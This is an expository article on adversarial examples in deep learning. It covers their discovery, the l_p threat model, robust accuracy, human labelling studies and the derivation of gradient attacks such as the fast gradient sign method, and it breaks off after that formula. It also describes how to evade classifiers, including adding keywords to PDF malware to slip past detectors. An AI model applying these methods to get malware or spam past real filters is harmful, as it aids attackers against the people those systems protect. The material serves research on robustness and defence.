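# Adversarial examples in deep learning: discovery, the l_p threat model, and uses in transfer learning, image generation and interpretability

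## What adversarial examples are and how they were discovered

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, with a small change chosen to make the model misclassify it. A person comparing the altered image with the original sees no important difference, and often none at all. Deep neural networks, which have dominated image recognition since about 2012, are vulnerable to such changes even when they classify ordinary photographs very accurately. Researchers discovered the effect while studying what networks learn. It soon became a security problem, and researchers later used adversarial examples to train and inspect networks.

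In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper that introduced it. He now prefers a wider meaning that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it started as a clean image. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, to which a state-of-the-art vision model gave the single tag "material". Most research keeps to the original sense of a slightly altered clean image, because a small enough change leaves the correct label in no doubt. Goodfellow also explains that few people had looked for adversarial examples earlier because, until about 2013, models made so many mistakes on ordinary test images that a mistake on a contrived one was not interesting.

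### Images, scores, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, and reading the pixels row by row gives a vector x with 784 entries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which gives 150,528 entries. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a perturbation r is a vector of the same length, added to x entry by entry.

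A neural network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and in most layers a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) then acts on each entry of the result. One such entry is a unit, or neuron. The last layer produces one score per class, z_1 to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

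p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the scores for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the network predicts "cat". The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, which here is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship.

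Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and the training algorithm takes many small steps in the opposite direction. It computes the gradient with the chain rule, working backwards from the loss layer by layer. For the cross-entropy, the first step is to compute the derivative with respect to each score z_k, which is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise. In the example, with "cat" correct, the three derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090.

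The same calculation works for the pixels. Holding the weights fixed and carrying the chain rule back to the image gives the input gradient, which has one number per pixel value. Adding a small perturbation r changes the loss by approximately the dot product of r and the input gradient. Someone who wants the network to err can therefore move the image along the gradient to raise the loss for the correct label. To get a particular wrong answer, they can instead compute the loss for that answer and move the image to lower it. OpenAI illustrates the second procedure by finding the direction in picture space that raises the probability of "cat" and pushing a picture of an airplane a little that way.

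### Spam filters and malware detectors

Attempts to fool classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied the evasion of spam filters. These linear filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in an e-mail and compared the total with a threshold. A spammer who knew the weights could misspell the words most strongly weighted towards spam and insert the words most strongly weighted towards legitimate mail. A few such changes got the message past the filter and left it readable.

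The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same at every input. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files on a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed the low success rate to a nonlinear transformation that an attacker would find hard to invert. Biggio and Roli object that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient at a given input shows which features of that input to change.

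Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this observation into an algorithm, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They wrote g(x) for the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample, the attack takes steps of fixed length against the gradient of g, returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever the sample has moved too far from the original, and stops when progress does. For a neural network with one hidden layer of m sigmoid units and a sigmoid output (which lies between 0 and 1, so that one shifts the threshold), the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to input i as

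g(1 − g) × Σ_k w_k d_k (1 − d_k) v_ki

where d_k is the output of hidden unit k, v_ki the weight from input i to that unit, and w_k the weight from the unit to the output.

Their first demonstration was on MNIST. They trained a linear SVM on 100 digits to distinguish "3" from "7", and allowed the attack to change the grey levels of a "3" by up to 5,000 in total, or 6.4 per pixel on average. The resulting image only weakly resembled a "7", but the SVM reliably classified it as one. The second demonstration was on PDF malware, using a detector that counted keywords in the file's structure. The attack only added keywords, because removing them can corrupt a PDF. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords almost always made a linear SVM classify a malicious file as benign.

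Neural networks looked much safer in this test because, according to Biggio and colleagues, the score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When they added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack began to work on neural networks too. They also tried an attacker who could not see the classifier, and who instead trained a substitute on 100 samples, labelled by querying the target, and attacked the substitute. Without the added term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge of the classifier.

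### The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, dates his own discovery of the effect to 2011 in an interview (Scale AI, *Christian Szegedy*) and says that the examples lay in his drawer for almost two years. He and his manager planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but never wrote it. The material appeared in late 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

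According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see which features of an image a network relies on, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label. They expected it to appear in the background or in the structure of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

The paper's first result, which later accounts often omit, concerns interpretation. Researchers commonly studied a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. The images that scored highest along a random direction seemed to share a theme just as often. They concluded that meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

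The evidence for this was a set of pictures judged by eye. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that people readily find a common theme in random collections, and asked how much meaning they would read into a random handful of training images. Without that control, both sides of the comparison are weaker. *Network Dissection* (2017) instead counted the distinct visual concepts that matched at least one unit in a layer, and repeated the count after rotating the layer's axes by increasing amounts. In AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition for photograph recognition, the count fell as the rotation grew. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that for most concepts the best single unit matched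 more closely than the best combination under a random rotation.

So the axes do have some special status, at least in the networks tested. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) points to the activation function as a likely reason, because it acts on each coordinate separately, which would favour the axes over other directions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, another image classifier, rotation again lowered the count, but it did not in a modified version with no activation function at the layer in question. The 2013 conclusion was therefore too strong, but the advice to look beyond single units has held up better. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, summarises work on deep networks as showing that interpretable neurons represent only a fraction of the features.

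**The smallest change that yields a chosen label.** For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues posed the following problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the network's predicted label and ‖r‖₂ is the l_2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The condition on the entries keeps the result a valid image. The difficulty is that f(x + r) is a label, which stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. The authors therefore moved the condition into the objective as a penalty:

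minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is very large, the best solution leaves the image and its label unchanged, while if c is very small, the image reaches the label l but may change more than necessary. The authors searched for a value of c that balances reaching l against keeping the change small. For each value, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective and keeps each variable within fixed limits. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the perturbations found are only approximately minimal.

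The authors reported the size of the changes as root-mean-square distortion, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, on a 0-to-1 scale. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images. This is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255, or an l_2 norm of about 2.5 for an input of 150,528 values. The paper shows photographs beside their altered versions, which look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labels all the altered ones "ostrich". The authors state that they picked the examples at random.

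MNIST allowed a closer comparison because the networks were small and quick to train. One had two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs (100-100-10). Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, or about 15 grey levels, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, caused no errors in the same network even at a distortion of 0.1, so the direction of the perturbation must account for the effect. Someone who tests a network with random noise will almost never hit on a harmful direction, which helps explain why the problem had escaped notice.

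Perturbations made against one network can carry over to others, which suggests that they don't just exploit accidents of one particular network. To test this, the authors split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes, 100-100-10 and 123-456-10, on the first half and another 100-100-10 network on the second. They then made perturbations against the first network and tested the other two on the altered digits.

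| Perturbation | Errors in the 123-456-10 network (same half of the data) | Errors in the second 100-100-10 network (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the first network, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, distortion 0.1 | under 3% | under 3% |

The 5.9% error rate is modest. The network trained on the other half of the data misclassified about 2.3% of unaltered test digits, so perturbations of the original size somewhat more than doubled its error rate. The 43% error rate is much harder to attribute to chance. The perturbations had been enlarged by about 60%, but noise of the same size had almost no effect, and the network shared no training images with the one under attack. The direction of these perturbations must therefore depend partly on the task or on how such networks learn it.

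Researchers dispute who first observed this cross-model transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli claim priority for the substitute-classifier experiment on PDF files, which came out earlier in 2013. Their claim is fair for transfer between models of the same type trained on different data. The MNIST experiments went further by also changing the network's shape. Researchers in the two lines of work seem to have known little of each other's results at the time. In November 2014, the Carnegie Mellon presenter was still suggesting that someone try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

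"Intriguing properties of neural networks" examined how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation, to see how such a small change to the input could change the network's answer. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ is never more than L‖r‖, so L bounds the factor by which the function can enlarge a perturbation r. For a fully connected layer with a rectifier activation, which replaces negative values with zero, L is at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Convolutional layers allow a similar calculation. The bounds for AlexNet's layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying these bounds gives a bound for the whole network of close to 800,000.

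This number is consistent with instability but does not prove it. The network would amplify a perturbation by the full product only if the perturbation left each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no perturbation is guaranteed to do so. The Carnegie Mellon presenter found the argument unpersuasive for a different reason, which is that a Lipschitz constant covers the worst case over all possible inputs, while the puzzle is about inputs close to ordinary images. Small bounds, however, would guarantee that no small perturbation could change the output by much, so the authors proposed penalising large bounds during training.

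"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports training on adversarial examples, probably their first constructive use in deep networks. The experiment trained a 100-100-10 network on MNIST, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replacing some with new ones made against the current network. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size using only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, that is about 40 fewer errors than with weight decay and about ten fewer than with dropout.

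The authors saw this gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the input images, and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers appeared to matter most. The 1.2% is an error rate on unaltered digits, so it doesn't measure whether the trained network was harder to fool. The Carnegie Mellon presenter wondered whether the procedure merely moved the adversarial examples somewhere else. Modern adversarial training, which aims at robustness itself, came later.

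To explain how a network can classify new images correctly yet fail on slightly altered versions of them, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples fill "pockets" of very low probability, which a random sample almost never hits but which lie close to virtually every test image. They compared them to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set could miss every pocket, and the measured accuracy would be high and would correctly describe performance on randomly drawn images.

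The picture fits the contrast with Gaussian noise, but it does not explain why training should leave such pockets or why two networks trained on entirely different data should have so many in the same places. The 2013 paper acknowledged that it was not known how often adversarial examples occur. At the Carnegie Mellon meeting, David Choi suggested that the cause might be geometric. In a space of very many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its surface, so most images would be close to some boundary between classes. The presenter guessed instead that the cause was too little training data, since ten million images are very few for a space with so many dimensions, and training rewards correct answers at those points without constraining the network between them. Neither of them offered a test. Within about a year of the paper, Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed that the cause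 was the networks' largely linear behaviour, which would make the harmful directions broad and easy to find. From that idea they derived a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method.

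## Deciding which changes count: the l_p threat model

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label. Most later researchers set a limit on the perturbation in advance and measure how often a model errs when an attacker may use any perturbation within that limit. The error rate depends heavily on the assumptions about the attacker, so researchers first state them in a threat model, a computer security term for a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

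### The attacker's goal, knowledge and options

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model gives any of the other nine labels, while a targeted attack might require the label "dog".

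A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, sometimes for a limited number of queries. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box access is the more cautious assumption when testing a defence. Research on defences also generally assumes that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker adapts to it. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train on them.

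The hardest choice is which changes to allow. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five options and look for a realistic attack to match each.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
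| Any input that looks or sounds genuine to a person | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In research on adversarial examples, the attacker usually receives a random test image and may add any perturbation whose l_p norm is at most epsilon. These rules don't quite match any row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues say that well over fifty papers on defences use them.

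### Norms, balls and budgets

For a perturbation r with entries r_1 to r_n, and any p of at least 1, the l_p norm is

‖r‖_p = (|r_1|^p + … + |r_n|^p)^(1/p)

The l_1 norm of a perturbation r is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is its Euclidean length. As p increases, the largest entry counts for more, and in the limit the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any value. The l_0 norm is the number of nonzero entries, though it isn't strictly a norm, because doubling r leaves it unchanged. For colour images, many authors count changed pixels instead of individual colour values.

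The ball of radius epsilon around an image x contains every x + r with ‖r‖_p ≤ epsilon. Researchers usually also require every value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1. In l_infinity the ball is a cube, so the attacker can change each value independently by up to epsilon. In l_2 and l_1 the limit applies to all the values together, and in l_1 the sum of the absolute changes can reach epsilon whether the attacker changes a few values or many. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) distinguish searching for the shortest perturbation, as in the 2013 experiments, from searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most within a fixed ball.

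The usual l_infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For MNIST it is much larger, at 0.3. The usual l_2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The l_infinity and l_2 budgets are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an l_2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual l_2 budget.

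| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Values changed | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

A faint change to the whole image that uses the full l_infinity budget has almost the same l_2 length as turning a single pixel from black to white, and this length is more than three times the usual l_2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 fits the l_2 budget but is sixteen times the l_infinity budget. Each budget allows changes that the other excludes, so a model that resists every perturbation within one may still fail within the other.

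The conventions are based more on convenience than on measurements of human vision. Norms are easy to compute and to analyse mathematically. They also help with labelling, because test images come with human labels and altered images do not. If no change within the ball can alter what the picture shows, every image in the ball can be given the label of the original image without further human labelling. Goodfellow argues that l_infinity suits this purpose better than the alternatives. Leaving out the digit 1, he searched MNIST for the closest pairs of images from different classes. The closest pair in l_1 is a 7 and a 9, at a distance of 19.9 in l_1 and 3.21 in l_2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 in random directions gives an l_1 length of 235 and an l_2 length of 8.4, yet the digit normally remains readable. An l_1 or l_2 ball large enough to include that noise could also include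 a different digit. The 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 in at least one pixel, so an l_infinity ball of radius 0.3 around either image excludes the other.

Pixel norms also became standard through habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers often choose epsilon arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few altered images. Once public rankings of defences adopted a value, new defences had to use it to be comparable.

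### Standard and robust risk

A ball gives "robust" an exact meaning. Let (x, y) be a random image with its correct label and f(x) the model's prediction.

Standard risk: the probability that f(x) ≠ y

Robust risk: the probability that f(x + r) ≠ y for at least one r with ‖r‖_p ≤ epsilon

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding risks. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball always contains r = 0. For training, researchers replace the yes-or-no error with the loss and minimise the largest loss in each image's ball, averaged over images.

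A CIFAR-10 model trained by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* illustrates the difference. It misclassified 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, for a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A standard set of attacks with an l_infinity budget of 8/255 raised the errors to 2,629, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The model had classified the additional 1,997 images correctly before they were perturbed. The true robust risk could be higher, since the attacks can miss harmful perturbations.

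The definition keeps the original label y for every image in the ball and sets no requirement for images outside it. Both choices are a problem when the norm does not match human judgement.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, a person would hardly notice the edge moving by one pixel. But the move switches the 32 pixels in one column from one extreme to the other. The l_infinity norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its l_2 norm is √96 ≈ 9.8, almost twenty times the usual budget.

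*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that rotations and translations alone cause state-of-the-art classifiers to err, and that training on randomly rotated and shifted images gives only a little protection. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), reports accuracy losses of 34% to 90% in these experiments, depending on the model and dataset. The attacker can find a bad rotation by trying a grid of angles and shifts, or by sampling some at random and keeping the worst. Neither method requires knowing the weights. Engstrom and colleagues also report that gradient methods, which work well inside l_p balls, do not reliably find the worst rotation. Models trained for l_infinity robustness remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019).

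### Changes of meaning inside the ball

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when a perturbation changes the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this an invariance example. They call the ordinary adversarial example, in which the model's label changes but the correct one does not, a sensitivity example. If the perturbation in an invariance example stays inside the l_p ball, robust risk counts the model's old answer as correct.

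They illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes an l_2 perturbation of length 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model that ignores every perturbation of this length will miss the pineapple, while a model made robust only to shorter perturbations can detect it but has no guarantee against the noise. For an image x, let epsilon*(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its correct label. If a model's prediction stays the same for every perturbation up to a budget above epsilon*(x), the model must misclassify at least one image within that budget. If the budget is below epsilon*(x), longer perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged can still fool the model.

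To test how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples from MNIST digits without using any model. For each digit, their algorithm slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes and selected the one closest to the digit in the chosen norm. It then made the digit as similar to that image as the perturbation limit allowed. For l_0, it also divided the difference into groups of pixels and tried applying only some of them, to keep the change small. One of the researchers made more examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

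Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They all agreed on the labels for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The researchers counted a perturbation as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label.

| How the digits were altered | Share to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, l_0 (median of 25 pixels changed in the successes) | 55% |
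| Algorithm, l_infinity, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l_infinity, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Algorithm, l_infinity, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l_infinity, budget 0.4 | 88% |

On the digits whose human label had changed, every robust model agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. At an l_infinity budget of 0.4, the ordinary network matched the new labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, matched them 8% of the time.

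Even a correct proof of robustness does not help here, because it assumes that the original label still applies. One model had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered at that budget, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time, close to guessing among ten classes.

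The MNIST budgets are about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so these percentages may not apply to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite some evidence from colour images, including a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the standard CIFAR-10 budget directly. They gave the 2,629 altered images on which their best model had failed to three members of the research team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can classify images on instruction. Each participant chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original images as well.

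Average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. The researchers called an altered image valid if two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Among these, 39% were deceptive, meaning most participants made the same mistake as the network, and most of the others showed no clear object. Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images the network got right, the researchers estimated human accuracy on the whole altered test set at 90.46%. Removing the invalid images would raise this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

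The sample was only three people from one team, and they saw the altered version of each picture before the original, so practice may explain part of the gap. The network also misclassified about a quarter of the images without any perturbation, and some of those were probably hard for people even when unaltered. Still, a drop of at least 21% for every person is hard to explain without the perturbations. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a more casual test with the same outcome. A lecture audience in Lausanne saw its examples, including a house altered within 8/255 to be classified as a road, and agreed with the attacker's label when choosing from a limited set of classes.

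The attacked model matters in both cases. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made against robust networks fooled people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. The standard budget therefore becomes less suitable as models improve. Nearly every successful attack at 8/255 on an ordinary network is a real error by the model, but for the best robust networks, more than a quarter of the recorded failures (727 of 2,629) are on pictures that may no longer match their labels. Discarding invalid pictures makes a benchmark's score fairer, but people would have to check the pictures again for each new model, because the attack produces different perturbations for each one.

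### Whether the rules describe a real attacker

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in an l_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They found that l_infinity perturbations of 25/255 could reliably mislead people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Gilmer and colleagues' broader objection would stand even if some norm matched human vision perfectly. They could not find a real system whose attackers need their changes to be undetectable. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept cropping or a border, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Attackers often prefer to be inconspicuous, but if a tiny perturbation fails, they can make a larger one or start from another image.

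Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, and many make it easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. They also attacked the strongest MNIST defence of the time, built to resist changes of up to 0.3 in l_infinity, by altering only the background pixels around each digit, by any amount. The digits stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random position and angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of it.

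One of the co-authors, Goodfellow, disagrees with part of this in the same paper. He thinks security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The errors that the fast gradient sign method finds occupy a negligible part of the space of images, yet an attacker can produce them on demand. On this view, a defence may be worth some loss of accuracy on clean images if attackers are common enough.

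The main defence of the l_p rules is that they make robustness claims testable. Anyone with a computer and a better attack can refute the claim that a model is 70% accurate under any l_infinity perturbation of 8/255, whereas checking that a model resists every change a person would overlook would require showing people an enormous number of pictures. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the l_p problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues accept that the exact rules encouraged a great deal of research, but they point out that the best methods for the toy problem optimised the l_p measure directly and had not carried over. The defence is convincing for basic research into how networks behave, but it does little to justify presenting l_p robustness as protection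 for a deployed product, because attackers can make changes outside the l_p ball.

### Other ways to bound a change

A modest extension is to require robustness in several balls at once. In the definition of robust risk, r may then come from the union of, for example, the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 and the l_2 ball of radius 0.5. A change that satisfies one budget now counts even if it far exceeds the other, which closes the gap seen in the CIFAR-10 table. Defense also becomes harder, because robustness to one kind of small perturbation can reduce robustness to another, as Tramèr and colleagues note. The union still excludes rotations and other unlisted changes, and some perturbations within it still change a picture's meaning.

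A more ambitious approach is to replace the norm with a distance that follows human perception. The most widely used is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes two images through a fixed network such as AlexNet, normalises the activations in several layers and measures how far apart they are. Its designers fitted weights for the layers' activations to people's judgements of which images look alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) builds a threat model on this distance. With φ(x) for the list of normalised activations, the attacker may submit any image x′ for which

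‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ epsilon

The bound is still a Euclidean ball, but in the space of activations, so the image's pixels may change a lot. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) uses this structure to seek guarantees under LPIPS, for classifiers that assign an image to the class of the nearest stored example.

But LPIPS depends on a neural network, which has adversarial examples of its own. *E-LPIPS* (2019) started from one photograph and moved its pixels towards those of a different one, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very unlike the original. It also found changes that looked small but produced a large LPIPS distance. Averaging the distance over many random transformations of the images reduced both effects. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* compared several measures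 with human judgements and cautioned against all of them, including pixel norms for every p and distances computed from a deep network.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is out of reach in practice, because constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is perfect in this sense if, for every image, all images with the same correct label are closer than any image with a different one. Anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example. But this condition is very strict, because it applies to images that are far apart as well as to near neighbours. A distance could fail it and still be much better than an l_p norm at recognising small harmless changes.

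Duhme and colleagues recently re-examined the choice of p by attacking nine image classifiers on four datasets with values from 1 to 2. For each value, they set the budget so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, which made the perturbations comparable in effect. They measured how sparse each perturbation was (how far it was concentrated in a few values) and how smooth (how gradually it varied across the image), because other researchers have linked both properties to being hard to notice. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. The best values were around 1.3 for convolutional networks and 1.4 to 1.5 for most transformers, a newer type of network. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1, as theory would suggest, though this may be partly because the attack algorithm changed between p = 1 and p = 1.01. The researchers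 did not test whether people could see the perturbations, so the results are a reason to doubt the habit of using only 1, 2 and infinity, but not yet evidence that 1.4 is closer to human vision.

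## Finding a perturbation that changes the prediction

An attacker looks either for the perturbation inside a fixed ball that raises the loss most or for the smallest one that changes the label. Solving either problem exactly for a large network takes too long, so the standard methods treat the network near the image as a linear function, for which the worst perturbation has a simple formula. The methods differ mainly in how many times they repeat this approximation and in which quantity they optimise.

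### The best step for a linear function

Let g be the input gradient at the image x. For a small perturbation r,

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g · r

Only the dot product g · r depends on r, so the attacker wants to make it as large as possible while keeping ‖r‖_p ≤ epsilon. Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

g · r ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l_q norm is the dual norm of the l_p norm. The loss can therefore rise by at most epsilon × ‖g‖_q in this approximation, and some r always reaches that maximum. In the l_infinity case, for example, each term g_i r_i is at most epsilon × |g_i|, and it reaches that value when r_i = epsilon × sign(g_i). The maximum of the sum is therefore epsilon × ‖g‖₁.

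| Norm of the budget | Dual norm | Best perturbation | Rise for g = (3, −1, 2) and epsilon = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | l_1 | Every entry changes by epsilon, with the sign of its gradient | 0.60 |
| l_2 | l_2 | epsilon × g / ‖g‖₂ | 0.37 |
| l_1 | l_infinity | The whole budget goes to the entry with the largest gradient | 0.30 |

A larger example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights that all have size 0.01 but differ in sign. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add up, and the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. This is about 55 times less, although the two perturbations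 have the same size in every l_p norm.

With n input values, the aligned change grows in proportion to n and the random one in proportion to √n. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the ratio of the aligned change to the random one would be about 388. Noise was similarly harmless in the 2013 experiments on MNIST, though whether linearity is why deep networks fail is a separate question.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

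Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the l_infinity formula directly to neural networks:

x′ = x + epsilon × sign(g)

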